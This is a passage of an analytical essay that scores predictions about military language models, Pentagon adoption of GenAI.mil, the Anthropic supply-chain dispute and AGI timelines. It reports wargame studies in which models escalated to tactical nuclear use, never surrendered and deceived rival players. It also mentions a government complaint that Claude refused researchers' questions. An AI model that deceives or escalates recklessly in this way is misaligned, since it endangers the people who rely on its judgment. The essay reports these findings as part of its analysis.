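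*In War and Society, Large Language Models* (Jensen, Atalan and Reynolds, 2024) replied that such behavior reflects a model's training data and instructions, and that a model told to de-escalate will look for ways to do so. It said models could be very useful for summarizing information and for training, but that they "cannot strategically reason" and weren't reliable enough to act alone.

Another experiment suggests that instructions have less effect than hoped. Max Lamparth and colleagues presented a fictional crisis between the United States and China to teams drawn from 214 national security experts, and to language models simulating similar teams. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but differed significantly on particular actions. Telling a model that the players it simulated were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the players' choices.

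How often language models recommend escalation depends heavily on the model. In a test of foreign policy decisions that Jensen and colleagues published in 2025, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended escalation significantly more often than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The finding that language models escalate is therefore too general to guide a commander who is choosing one.

Newer models haven't become reliably cautious. In *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Models used tactical nuclear weapons in nearly every game, and none ever chose to surrender or give way, although some reduced the violence. But they also tried to deceive each other, and reasoned about what their opponent believed and would do next. This is hard to reconcile with the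 claim that language models can't reason strategically, though it also shows that a model can do so without having good judgment.

These games cannot show whether a model would be a good commander. A model may be willing to use nuclear weapons in a simulation because of how the researchers wrote the rules, and a real crisis has no known correct response to judge the model against. The results are still a good reason not to let a model act alone, since two models given the same crisis may respond very differently.

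### Use and value

Showing that language models have military value would take evidence that staffs using them work faster, make fewer mistakes or achieve more than similar staffs without them. Daily use is not enough evidence, because an army can use a tool regularly without fighting any better.

The strongest evidence is for speed. Officials told Bloomberg that preparing lists of proposed targets used to take hours, but Maven did much of this work in several minutes before the attack on Iran. A Georgetown University study cited in The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* reported that an Army targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven could match the output of some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Both comparisons cover Maven as a whole, and the Georgetown study dates from 2024, so most of the gain it describes probably came from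 data fusion and image recognition, the kind of AI that Kendall had praised.

Target counts are a poor measure of planning speed. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the 1,000 targets of the first day as ten times what was possible before Maven. But the number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within range and on what the president orders. Staff had also prepared the opening targets in advance. By April 9, the total had passed 13,000, according to Central Command figures in Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare*. That is about 320 a day over 41 days, less than a third of the first day's rate. If the software had limited the number of strikes, the rate should not have fallen so far as staff gained experience with it.

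There is no public measurement of accuracy. The Pentagon has not released an error rate for targets chosen with or without Maven, and neither rate can be calculated from one terrible mistake. A fair test would be relatively simple. Two staffs would get the same files, some of them out of date, and only one staff would have a language model. Researchers would record how long each staff took and how many outdated files it caught.

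The effect on the war's outcome is the hardest to judge. Nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces, and few oil tankers were risking the Strait of Hormuz. In July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that his list of targets was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The war is good evidence that striking targets faster is not enough to win, but it is weak evidence about how useful language models are, because even a perfect assistant could not have won a campaign whose targets had little connection to its aims.

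The most persuasive sign that Claude was useful is that the Pentagon struggled to stop using it. The government had publicly broken with Anthropic and given agencies six months to remove its products, yet planners kept using Claude through the opening of a major war. One of the Post's sources said that the administration might use its legal powers to keep the technology if Anthropic cut off access before a replacement was ready. Part of the reason was surely the difficulty of rebuilding software in the middle of a war. Still, commanders would have had little reason to accept the embarrassment of relying on Claude if it had only "limited utility".

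### Verdicts

Kendall never called language models irrelevant. The table includes that stronger claim because people often read his remark that way.

| Date | Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Generative AI has limited military utility "so far" | Held, then overtaken | By 2026, Central Command was using a language model in a major war and found it hard to give up |
| June 2023 | The military can't yet rely on it to write operational orders | Held | Models support planning, but there is no known case of a force relying on one for its orders |
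| Not Kendall's | Language models are irrelevant to war | Failed | The Pentagon confirmed under oath that it uses one within Project Maven |
| August 2023 | Machine learning can't do the kind of reasoning that command requires | Not scoreable | Models infer hidden rules in games, but nobody has set a test for war |
| August 2023 | AI can't command, however much data or computing power it has | Open | People officially kept the final decisions, so the war with Iran did not test this |
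| September 2024 | Language models can't reason strategically | Held, then overtaken | Models planned, deceived and anticipated opponents in the 2026 games, though often with reckless results |

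## Predictions about government adoption and the labs' defense contracts

Even when a language model is useful, a government has to buy it, approve it for its networks and teach people to use it. Several skeptics expected this to take the Pentagon a long time. Others thought the Pentagon would adopt language models only after building its own.

### What the skeptics predicted

In June 2023, Maynard Holliday ruled out ChatGPT "in its present instantiation" and expected the Pentagon to use models trained on its own data instead. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon planning joint development efforts for ‘multimodal’ generative AI* (2023), government laboratories, universities and companies such as Microsoft would build the models together once the department had labeled its video and signals data. Holliday thought the Pentagon would have its own models in "months to years". DefenseScoop told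 readers not to expect the Pentagon to buy generative AI off the shelf.

Defense One's *The Pentagon’s Ambitious AI Plans Look Less and Less Like ChatGPT* (2023) predicted that US Central Command's breakthrough in the years ahead would probably look less like a text generator than a knowledge graph, a database of how things are related. Andrew Moore, an adviser to the command, wanted one that could link a ship's strange course to its owners or its financing.

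Other skeptics thought the Pentagon's own habits would slow it down. Gregory Allen of CSIS had studied how Ukraine got AI tools to its troops within weeks. In DefenseScoop's *It's about the DOD* (2023), he concluded that much of what made this hard for the Pentagon had nothing to do with AI. That December, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the Defense Department couldn't fully identify who was in its AI workforce, and so couldn't forecast what workers it would need.

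Axios' *AI hits trust hurdles with U.S. military* (2024) quoted an even broader claim, that the military adopts leading-edge technology only when war forces it to experiment or when a few officers are "like dogs on a bone". Another expert in the article said staff officers were running plenty of experiments but there was "no mechanism" for passing on what they learned.

Horowitz and Kahn's September 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article described "entrenched lags" in government computing, caused by decades of bureaucracy and separate systems. In the text that Vandenbroeck reposted, they wrote that adopting AI at scale would probably take billions of dollars in procurement over the next few years, especially for the Pentagon. They also cited industry surveys in which 88% of AI pilots never reached production, and a projection by the research firm Gartner that companies would scrap 40% of their AI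 agent deployments by 2027.

Horowitz and Kahn cited those two figures to describe private companies' difficulties, not to predict how government adoption would go. They hoped a successful government program would reduce those difficulties. A high failure rate among pilots also doesn't imply low use. If an organization runs 25 pilots and keeps three, 88% have failed, but one of the three could be a chatbot that the entire staff uses.

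In August 2026, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) predicted that barriers to military AI, including entrenched culture, slow bureaucracy and a weakened industrial base, would be hard to overcome quickly "without an existential motivator". It expected a total war against an equal opponent to reduce most of these barriers, but said they would still be significant in a limited war.

### Why the Pentagon adopts software slowly

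Almost any program that handles the Pentagon's data needs an authority to operate (ATO), a responsible official's formal decision that its security risks are acceptable. The developer has to document the program, have it tested and fix the problems testers find. One organization's approval doesn't oblige another to accept the program, so the developer may have to repeat much of this work. Allen thought Ukraine could move faster partly because it had no such rules.

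The Pentagon also keeps its information on separate networks. NIPRNet carries unclassified material, SIPRNet carries material up to secret, and JWICS carries top secret intelligence. Mack Institute's *Generative AI Adoption in the US Military* notes that this separation makes it harder to trick a model into revealing secrets, since only people with clearance can reach the model. But a model approved only for NIPRNet can't process secret documents, and the developer needs separate approval and servers for each network.

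Budgets add to the delay. The Pentagon begins planning its spending about two years ahead, and when Congress passes a stopgap budget, the department usually can't start new programs. Few officials could have asked in 2021 for money to spend on a chatbot in 2023, because ChatGPT hadn't come out yet.

Data is a separate obstacle to adoption. Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, told the 2023 conference that the department had built its "pipes of data" to be independent of each other, and that cleaning and labeling the data took a long time. A commander who wants to know which units are short of spare parts may need records from several systems that use different names for the same part.

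Testing also takes time, for the reasons Craig Martell gave when he asked for a standard of accuracy for each use. A general-purpose chatbot is especially hard to test because nobody can list everything its users will ask.

The delay from these steps matters more for AI than for most software because models improve so quickly. If the length of task that the best models can handle doubles every four and a half months, as in METR's data, the newest model could handle tasks 16 times as long as the approved model could after an 18-month approval, but only 36% longer after a two-month approval.

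An article in War on the Rocks argued that slow adoption was not necessarily a fault, because the Pentagon usually overcorrects when it reorganizes around a technology that seems transformative, and the results are costly and hard to undo. However, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* warned that if the Pentagon cut its workforce while treating AI as a research project, it could end up with too few people to work in the old way and no tools to work in a new one.

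### From Task Force Lima to NIPRGPT

In August 2023, two months after Holliday's remarks, the Pentagon set up Task Force Lima to study generative AI. On September 29, the Space Force temporarily barred its staff from using web-based generative AI on government computers without specific approval. The ban made the skeptics' expectations look reasonable, but the reason for it was the risk to the service's data, which would have applied even if the chatbots never made a mistake. The Space Force's chief technology officer, Lisa Costa, nevertheless wrote that such tools would transform the service's work.

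The Air Force Research Laboratory opened an experimental chatbot, NIPRGPT, in June 2024. It ran on NIPRNet, the military's unclassified network, and let the Air Force and Space Force try a language model without sending their data to a public website. It had 80,000 users within three months. The Army had its own chatbot, CamoGPT, which could also handle secret data on SIPRNet. The U.S. Army's *Army Intelligence* states that development began in the fall of 2023 and the first deployment came in spring 2024. At the time of that article, CamoGPT had 75,000 users and no connection to the internet.

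By the end of 2024, the Pentagon's AI office considered the exploratory phase finished. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that the office closed Task Force Lima on December 11, a few months early, and set up an AI Rapid Capabilities Cell with $100 million to speed adoption. In the task force's closing summary, the office recommended limiting the department's own research to military tasks for which commercial products were inadequate. It also said that conflicting policies and a shortage of computing power, especially on classified networks, made it hard to expand the best pilots.

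NIPRGPT spread quickly but still ran into barriers to adoption. According to SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*, about 700,000 people across the Pentagon eventually used the chatbot. But the Army blocked it in April 2025 over "cybersecurity and data governance", even though another part of the Pentagon ran it, and the Air Force shut it down on December 31. A survey of pilot programs would count it among those that never reached production, though it had probably introduced more military personnel to language models than any earlier program.

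### Contracts with the labs

Holliday and the other skeptics focused mostly on what the Pentagon would accept. The AI companies also had to be willing to sell to it, and their policies changed quickly. In January 2024, OpenAI removed its general ban on "military and warfare" uses but still prohibited using its products to develop weapons. That November, Meta allowed US national security agencies and their contractors to use its Llama models. In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. Anthropic also loosened its terms for national security customers but kept two restrictions that later led to its dispute with the Pentagon.

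In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. It initially committed just under $2 million to OpenAI, about 1% of the maximum, according to the contract notice. Even the full $800 million for all four companies would be about a thousandth of one year's defense budget.

OpenAI's contract was an "other transaction agreement", which isn't subject to the normal federal purchasing rules. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that federal agencies used such agreements to develop more advanced AI. In some other purchases, companies approached agencies that had set no specific requirement for AI. Both practices let an agency start sooner than the usual process allows, because in that process officials define what they need before asking companies to compete.

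### GenAI.mil

On December 9, 2025, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives its personnel access to commercial language models, starting with a government version of Google's Gemini. Military Times' *Pentagon taps Google Gemini, launches new site to boost AI use* (2025) reported that users log in with their department identity cards, that the site is approved for sensitive but unclassified information, and that Gemini can check its answers against Google Search. The department offered everyone free training.

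The Defense Department's leaders also pressed staff hard to use GenAI.mil. Within two months, every service except the Coast Guard, which is not part of the department, had made it their main AI platform. DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* quoted a Navy spokesperson who called it "the mandated platform", and reported 1.1 million unique users to date. Some users and experts objected that the department had rolled it out without enough training or evaluation. SOAA reported one defense official's complaint that NIPRGPT had been more capable than the early version of GenAI.mil.

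ChatGPT took longer to arrive. In mid-June 2026, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies Deployment of ChatGPT for 3 Million Pentagon Personnel* said it would be available in early July. It came about two months late, together with Grok, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported on September 1 in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*. That delay is short by Pentagon standards and much shorter than the years many skeptics expected.

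GenAI.mil's rapid growth is consistent with Allen's diagnosis. The Pentagon had taken more than a year to study generative AI, but it got the technology to a million people in under two months once its leaders insisted. If adoption had been slow mainly because the technology was immature, changing the Pentagon's rules and priorities would have made little difference. Chatbots had also improved a great deal since 2023, so politics alone doesn't explain the growth.

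### Whether Holliday was right about custom models

Holliday was right about the public ChatGPT of 2023. The version on GenAI.mil uses newer models in an environment approved for sensitive government data. He also expected the department to want models that could handle both images and text, as Gemini does.

He was wrong about who would build them. DefenseScoop described the early tools NIPRGPT, CamoGPT and Ask Sage as purpose-built options trained on military data. But they became less important as the Pentagon turned to commercial models for most of its staff. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set* calls GenAI.mil the only approved AI platform, though the Army said it would not completely cut off its older tools.

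Martell had disagreed with this plan while he and Holliday were both at the Pentagon. In February 2024, he said that paying industry for models was better and more efficient because businesses would always be at the cutting edge, The Washington Times (2024) reported. Task Force Lima recommended something similar ten months later. He was right mainly because of the cost of delay calculated above. A custom model would begin to fall behind as soon as its developers finished it, and the department would have to keep paying to train replacements.

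Developers also found a cheaper way to get much of what Holliday wanted. Breaking Defense quoted him as saying that a military-specific body of data would help models understand the department's jargon and earn its trust. But a model can use a document it wasn't trained on if software finds the relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. The Army's chatbot for recruiters, Staff Sgt. Star, searches approved policies this way to explain which waiver an applicant needs, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. The Pentagon can then update the documents without retraining the model, and it doesn't have to let a company train on its data, which the ChatGPT agreement prohibits.

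Much less is publicly known about classified systems. Anthropic sold national security agencies a version of Claude called ClaudeGov, and some intelligence agency may have trained a model on its own classified data. Holliday's prediction could therefore be more accurate for a few specialized jobs than for the platform with two million users.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's contract allowed many military uses of Claude but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes a later court opinion and gives the dates on which the disagreement grew.

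- January 2026: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts.
- February 24: He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept that term.
- February 26: Anthropic refused.
- March 3: Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk.
- March 6: The department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days at the latest.

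A supply chain risk designation lets the Pentagon exclude a product from its systems and from its contractors' work for it. Officials normally use the label for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. In this case, the Pentagon worried that Anthropic's restrictions could stop Claude from working when troops needed it. It cited an agency where Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions, and a possible operation that Anthropic had said would break its terms, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

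Anthropic replied that it had no hostile intent, that the government was punishing it for its public statements about AI safety, and that the Pentagon had less drastic options. It had also resolved the refusals the government complained about. The two sides disagreed about who should decide the limits on a powerful tool. The Pentagon thought the legal limits were enough, while Anthropic wanted two more in the contract.

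Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company on the statute that covers the risk of an "adversary" sabotaging a system. She found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, quotes the phrase "unlawful retaliation".

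On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. That law covers risks from "any person", not just an adversary, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority held that the supplier's motive didn't matter and that Hegseth's judgment only had to be reasonable. The dissenting judge thought this law required malice too. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter ClaudeGov after delivery, but the majority found it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

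The two laws define risk differently, which helps reconcile the rulings. In practice, the Pentagon needed to prevail under only one of them. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advised defense contractors to treat the designation as binding. The same reasoning could apply to any American company whose restrictions conflict with what the Pentagon considers necessary.

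On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed three major rulings that favored the government since 2018. The court appears not to have decided by the start of December 2026, so the designation is still in force.

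The ban seems to have been incomplete. In the spring of 2026, the press reported that the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities. In May, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, called Mythos "a separate national security moment" that the government as a whole was handling. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) recalls this remark and reports that Michael told CNBC on November 20 that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". His answer doesn't rule out other uses, including the defensive work for which he had praised Mythos.

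Civilian agencies kept buying Claude after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic. On October 27, the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, announced a 40% discount on Claude for federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic told customers that about 500 such organizations already used Claude, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. The new price replaced an offer of $1 per user that was due to expire four days later. Horowitz and Kahn had described access to the leading models as virtually free "at least for now", and they were right to add that qualification.

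None of the skeptics predicted a dispute of this kind. They expected security rules and bad data to keep models out, but a supplier's terms led the Pentagon to remove a model it was already using. Overall adoption hardly suffered, since weekly use of GenAI.mil passed two million in September, when the deadline for removing Claude arrived. The other labs could supply models for office work, although Central Command had found Claude hard to give up during a war.

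The dispute also makes Holliday's plan look better than his forecast, because a model the Pentagon had trained itself would have come without a supplier's conditions. That model would probably also have been much weaker. By 2026 the Pentagon had chosen capability over control, and it then objected to the supplier's conditions.

### Four measures of adoption

People who argue about whether the Pentagon has adopted AI often use different measures. A contract ceiling is the most the department may spend, and an account shows that somebody logged in at least once. Regular use is better evidence that people find a tool worthwhile, but it doesn't show that the tool has changed how they work.

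| Measure | Best public figure | Main weakness | Supports the skeptics? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract ceilings | $800 million for four labs, 2025 | The government may spend far less | Partly, since the guaranteed sums were small |
| Accounts | Almost 1.7 million users, July 2026 | May include people who tried it once | No |
| Regular use | More than 2 million users in one week, September 2026 | Doesn't show how much each person used it | No |
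| Changed work | One Army cyber task cut from 100 hours to 15 | An official's own figure, for one task | Yes, because no department-wide measurement exists |

The account figure comes from Kelley (2026), *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, and the weekly figure from Graham (2026), *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. If about three million people have access, two-thirds of them used the site that week. Some may have been curious about ChatGPT and Grok, which had been added about three weeks earlier, so that week's figure could overstate normal use. It is also unclear whether the 1.5 million users reported in June were daily users. Constantin (2026), *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, described them as "daily", but other reports of the same total did not.

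The evidence that AI has changed how people work is mostly anecdotes from officials who promote the tools. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, described the Army cyber task in the table at a conference in November 2026. He said his team had also cut the time for one type of soccer World Cup incident report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Michael said in June that AI had cut the work on a report to Congress from 200 staff hours to five, according to ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports* (2026).

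These are large savings if the results are equally good, but neither official appears to have published a comparison of quality. In Michael's example, it is also easy to save time by doing worse work. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) used the headline quotation "Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can". A member of Congress who receives a fluent but shallow report may not know what it left out.

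Changing the department as a whole would also take a great many such savings. Three million people working 2,000 hours each put in six billion hours a year. Saving 1% of that time would free 60 million hours, equal to about 300,000 reports like Michael's. Millions of people could achieve this by each saving a few minutes a day, but nobody has shown that they do. A fair test would give GenAI.mil to some randomly chosen offices before others, then compare how long their work took and how often someone had to correct it. The Pentagon lost an easy chance to run this test when it gave the site to everyone at once.

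### What auditors found

The audits mostly cover AI in general, including image recognition and autonomous weapons, so they can't measure how well chatbots are working. But they show which of the old barriers remained.

Management was the most persistent problem. In November 2024, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's* concluded that the CDAO still had to act to govern AI effectively. In April 2026, GAO found that the Pentagon and three other agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases, so officials could repeat each other's mistakes. In October 2026, nearly three years after first reporting that the Pentagon had not assigned responsibility for identifying its AI workforce, GAO was still urging Congress to make it do so.

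GAO's October report also examined how the Pentagon oversees AI, and Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) gives the main findings. The division responsible for safe use had filled three of its ten positions by February, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were unfinished in April. The council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

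GAO also surveyed officials in charge of ten AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in operations, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the systems continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to estimate how common these problems are, and some were at an early stage.

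Data also remained a problem. MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* reported in October 2026 that the CDAO was working to connect 800 data sources, and that the Defense Logistics Agency was trying to replace several conflicting records with one authoritative source. Horowitz had described these separate "pipes" more than three years earlier. Predicting which spare parts the Navy will need next year requires a clean database, but drafting a memo doesn't, so GenAI.mil could grow without this work.

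The Pentagon therefore got around some of the barriers without removing them. It bought a commercial service already approved for sensitive data, restricted it to unclassified work, and let people use it before the oversight offices had enough staff. Skeptics who assumed the department would insist on removing those barriers first overestimated its caution. The Carnegie Endowment argued for modernizing testing instead of eliminating it, because troops who don't trust a system will avoid it. If that is right, adoption that skips testing could slow after a serious failure.

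### Verdicts

The two Axios claims came from people the outlet quoted, and Horowitz and Kahn cited the 88% and 40% figures from other sources.

| Date | Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Pentagon's own rules do much to slow its adoption of AI | Held | Use grew very fast once its leaders changed their priorities |
| June 2023 | The Pentagon won't use ChatGPT "in its present instantiation" | Held | It adopted a newer version, in a secure environment |
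| June 2023 | It will use models trained on its own data instead of buying them off the shelf | Failed | Its main platform uses commercial models, though some earlier tools were purpose-built |
| June 2023 | Central Command's breakthrough will look more like a knowledge graph than a text generator | Held | Most of Maven's gain probably came from combining data and recognizing images, though the command also used Claude |
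| December 2023 | The Pentagon can't identify its AI workforce or forecast its needs | Held | GAO was still asking for action in October 2026 |
| May 2024 | The military adopts new technology only in war or when a few officers are determined | Not scoreable | Almost any successful program has a determined supporter |
| May 2024 | It has no mechanism for passing on lessons from its experiments | Held, then overtaken | By late 2026 a task force was spreading tools between units, though lessons from purchases still went uncollected |
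| September 2025 | Entrenched lags in government systems are hindering innovation | Held | Separate data systems remained a problem in October 2026, though chatbots spread despite them |
| September 2025 | Adoption at scale will probably take billions in procurement | Open | Chatbots reached two million people on contracts with low ceilings, but wider uses may cost far more |
| September 2025 | 88% of pilots never reach production | Not scoreable | It describes past results in industry and isn't a forecast for government |
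| September 2025 | Companies will scrap 40% of agent deployments by 2027 | Open | The date has not come |
| August 2026 | Barriers to military AI will be hard to overcome quickly without an existential threat | Open | Office use spread without one, but the forecast covers much more than chatbots |

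## Predictions about when AGI would arrive and what it would decide

The Pentagon gave chatbots to most of its staff without waiting for AGI, which is close to what Horowitz and Kahn had recommended. They doubted that superintelligence was about to arrive and that reaching it first would settle the competition with China. Their prediction about timing can be checked as the years pass, but the one about China is harder to test because it concerns what would follow an event that, by most definitions, hasn't happened yet.

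### The dates

Kannegieter called Aschenbrenner's prediction of "AGI by 2027" too bullish. He cited technical obstacles and a survey in which AI researchers gave even odds of automating complex knowledge work like their own by 2060, and of automating all labor only in the 2100s. He noted that AGI would still be early by the survey's standard if it arrived a decade after 2027.

His figures match a survey of 2,778 researchers that the group AI Impacts ran in late 2023, but he left out the result closest to the question. The researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. They gave a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation by 2116. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so much of that 69-year gap probably comes from the wording. Most researchers disagreed with Aschenbrenner,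 but their 10% estimate for 2027, the year he predicted, used a stricter definition than his. Their 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey, which brought it closer to his.

Horowitz and Kahn called imminent superintelligence unlikely but set no deadline. One sign they cited was waning enthusiasm among its proponents. In the text that Vandenbroeck reposted, they note that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had begun to complain about an obsession with superintelligence, and that Altman had called AGI "not a useful concept". Altman's remark turned out to be a poor guide to what OpenAI would say a year later. The article also mentions that Altman told Donald Trump in January 2025 that AGI would arrive within Trump's term, which ends in January 2029.

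Lindsay put the chances at "approximately zero" rather than zero only because quantum mechanics also allows the planet to spontaneously turn into a giant baby.

### Whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that executives thought the release could mark the moment AI equaled human capabilities. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer had any contractual effect, as it once had in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes this answer and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. Altman had reportedly said much the same a few days before the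 launch, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also said AGI had arrived. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) points out that he gave no definition or further evidence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, objected that such announcements confuse the debate. He accepted that Astra was a real advance in areas such as programming, but saw no evidence that it was capable in all areas.

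OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* compares this definition with Astra's results and notes that OpenAI did not formally claim in its launch materials to have met it. Astra scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate multi-step workflows. Without human scores on the same tests, these figures can't show whether Astra outperforms people. But Astra failed more than half of the AutomationBench workflows, so it is not ready to do most jobs without direction.

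Brockman thought that people looking back in a couple of years would date AGI to "about this time", as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes him. Nobody can check that yet, but the definitions used in the dispute over timing give a clearer answer.

| Source of the definition | What AGI must do | Met by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, as Kannegieter describes it | Automate complex knowledge work at or above human level | No, since agents still fail most half-day research tasks |
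| OpenAI's charter | Outperform people, with high autonomy, at most economically valuable work | Not shown |
| Horowitz and Kahn | Match or exceed human cognition, including the ability to learn new things | No, since models don't keep learning in use |
| Lindsay | Exceed people in all cognitive areas as a single system | No |

The strongest objection to this table is that it judges a system by its worst skills. In late November, the blogger Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Anthropic had then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If other mathematicians confirm that the formal statement is the right one, AI will have contributed to a proof that generations of mathematicians had failed to find. An AI system can evidently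 do that and still be unreliable at an office workflow. Nobody who predicted AGI "by 2027" specified how to weigh mathematical achievements against unreliability at office work.

A claim about an internal OpenAI system would be even harder to check. In September, TMTPost's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* reported that OpenAI executives thought they were 80% of the way to AGI and expected to have it internally by the end of 2026. OpenAI doesn't appear to have confirmed the report.

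### AI that speeds up AI research

Aschenbrenner expected AGI to lead to superintelligence through what is usually called recursive self-improvement, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help. No lab has publicly shown this, though there is now good evidence for the weaker claim that AI makes human researchers faster.

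The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For 11 weeks, METR's researchers examined Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that faster growth in computing power was not the reason. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

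The estimate is uncertain, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other labs' models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds two of METR's own caveats, either of which could make the acceleration look larger than it is. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in METR's comparison period.

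Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that publishing this evidence could have given other developers a roadmap. That may be true, but without the evidence, outsiders have to trust METR's judgment.

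METR's earlier conduct is a reason to give it some trust. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's argument about automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticized Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey and for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. METR applied the same standard in the autumn, when it treated informal polls of Anthropic's staff, who estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, as very weak evidence.

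The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated how often the company's agents completed research tasks on their own, and the figures show how much still depends on people.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The averages hide large differences between types of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found fast progress in public models too, and warned that progress was becoming harder to measure.

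### When a speedup sustains itself

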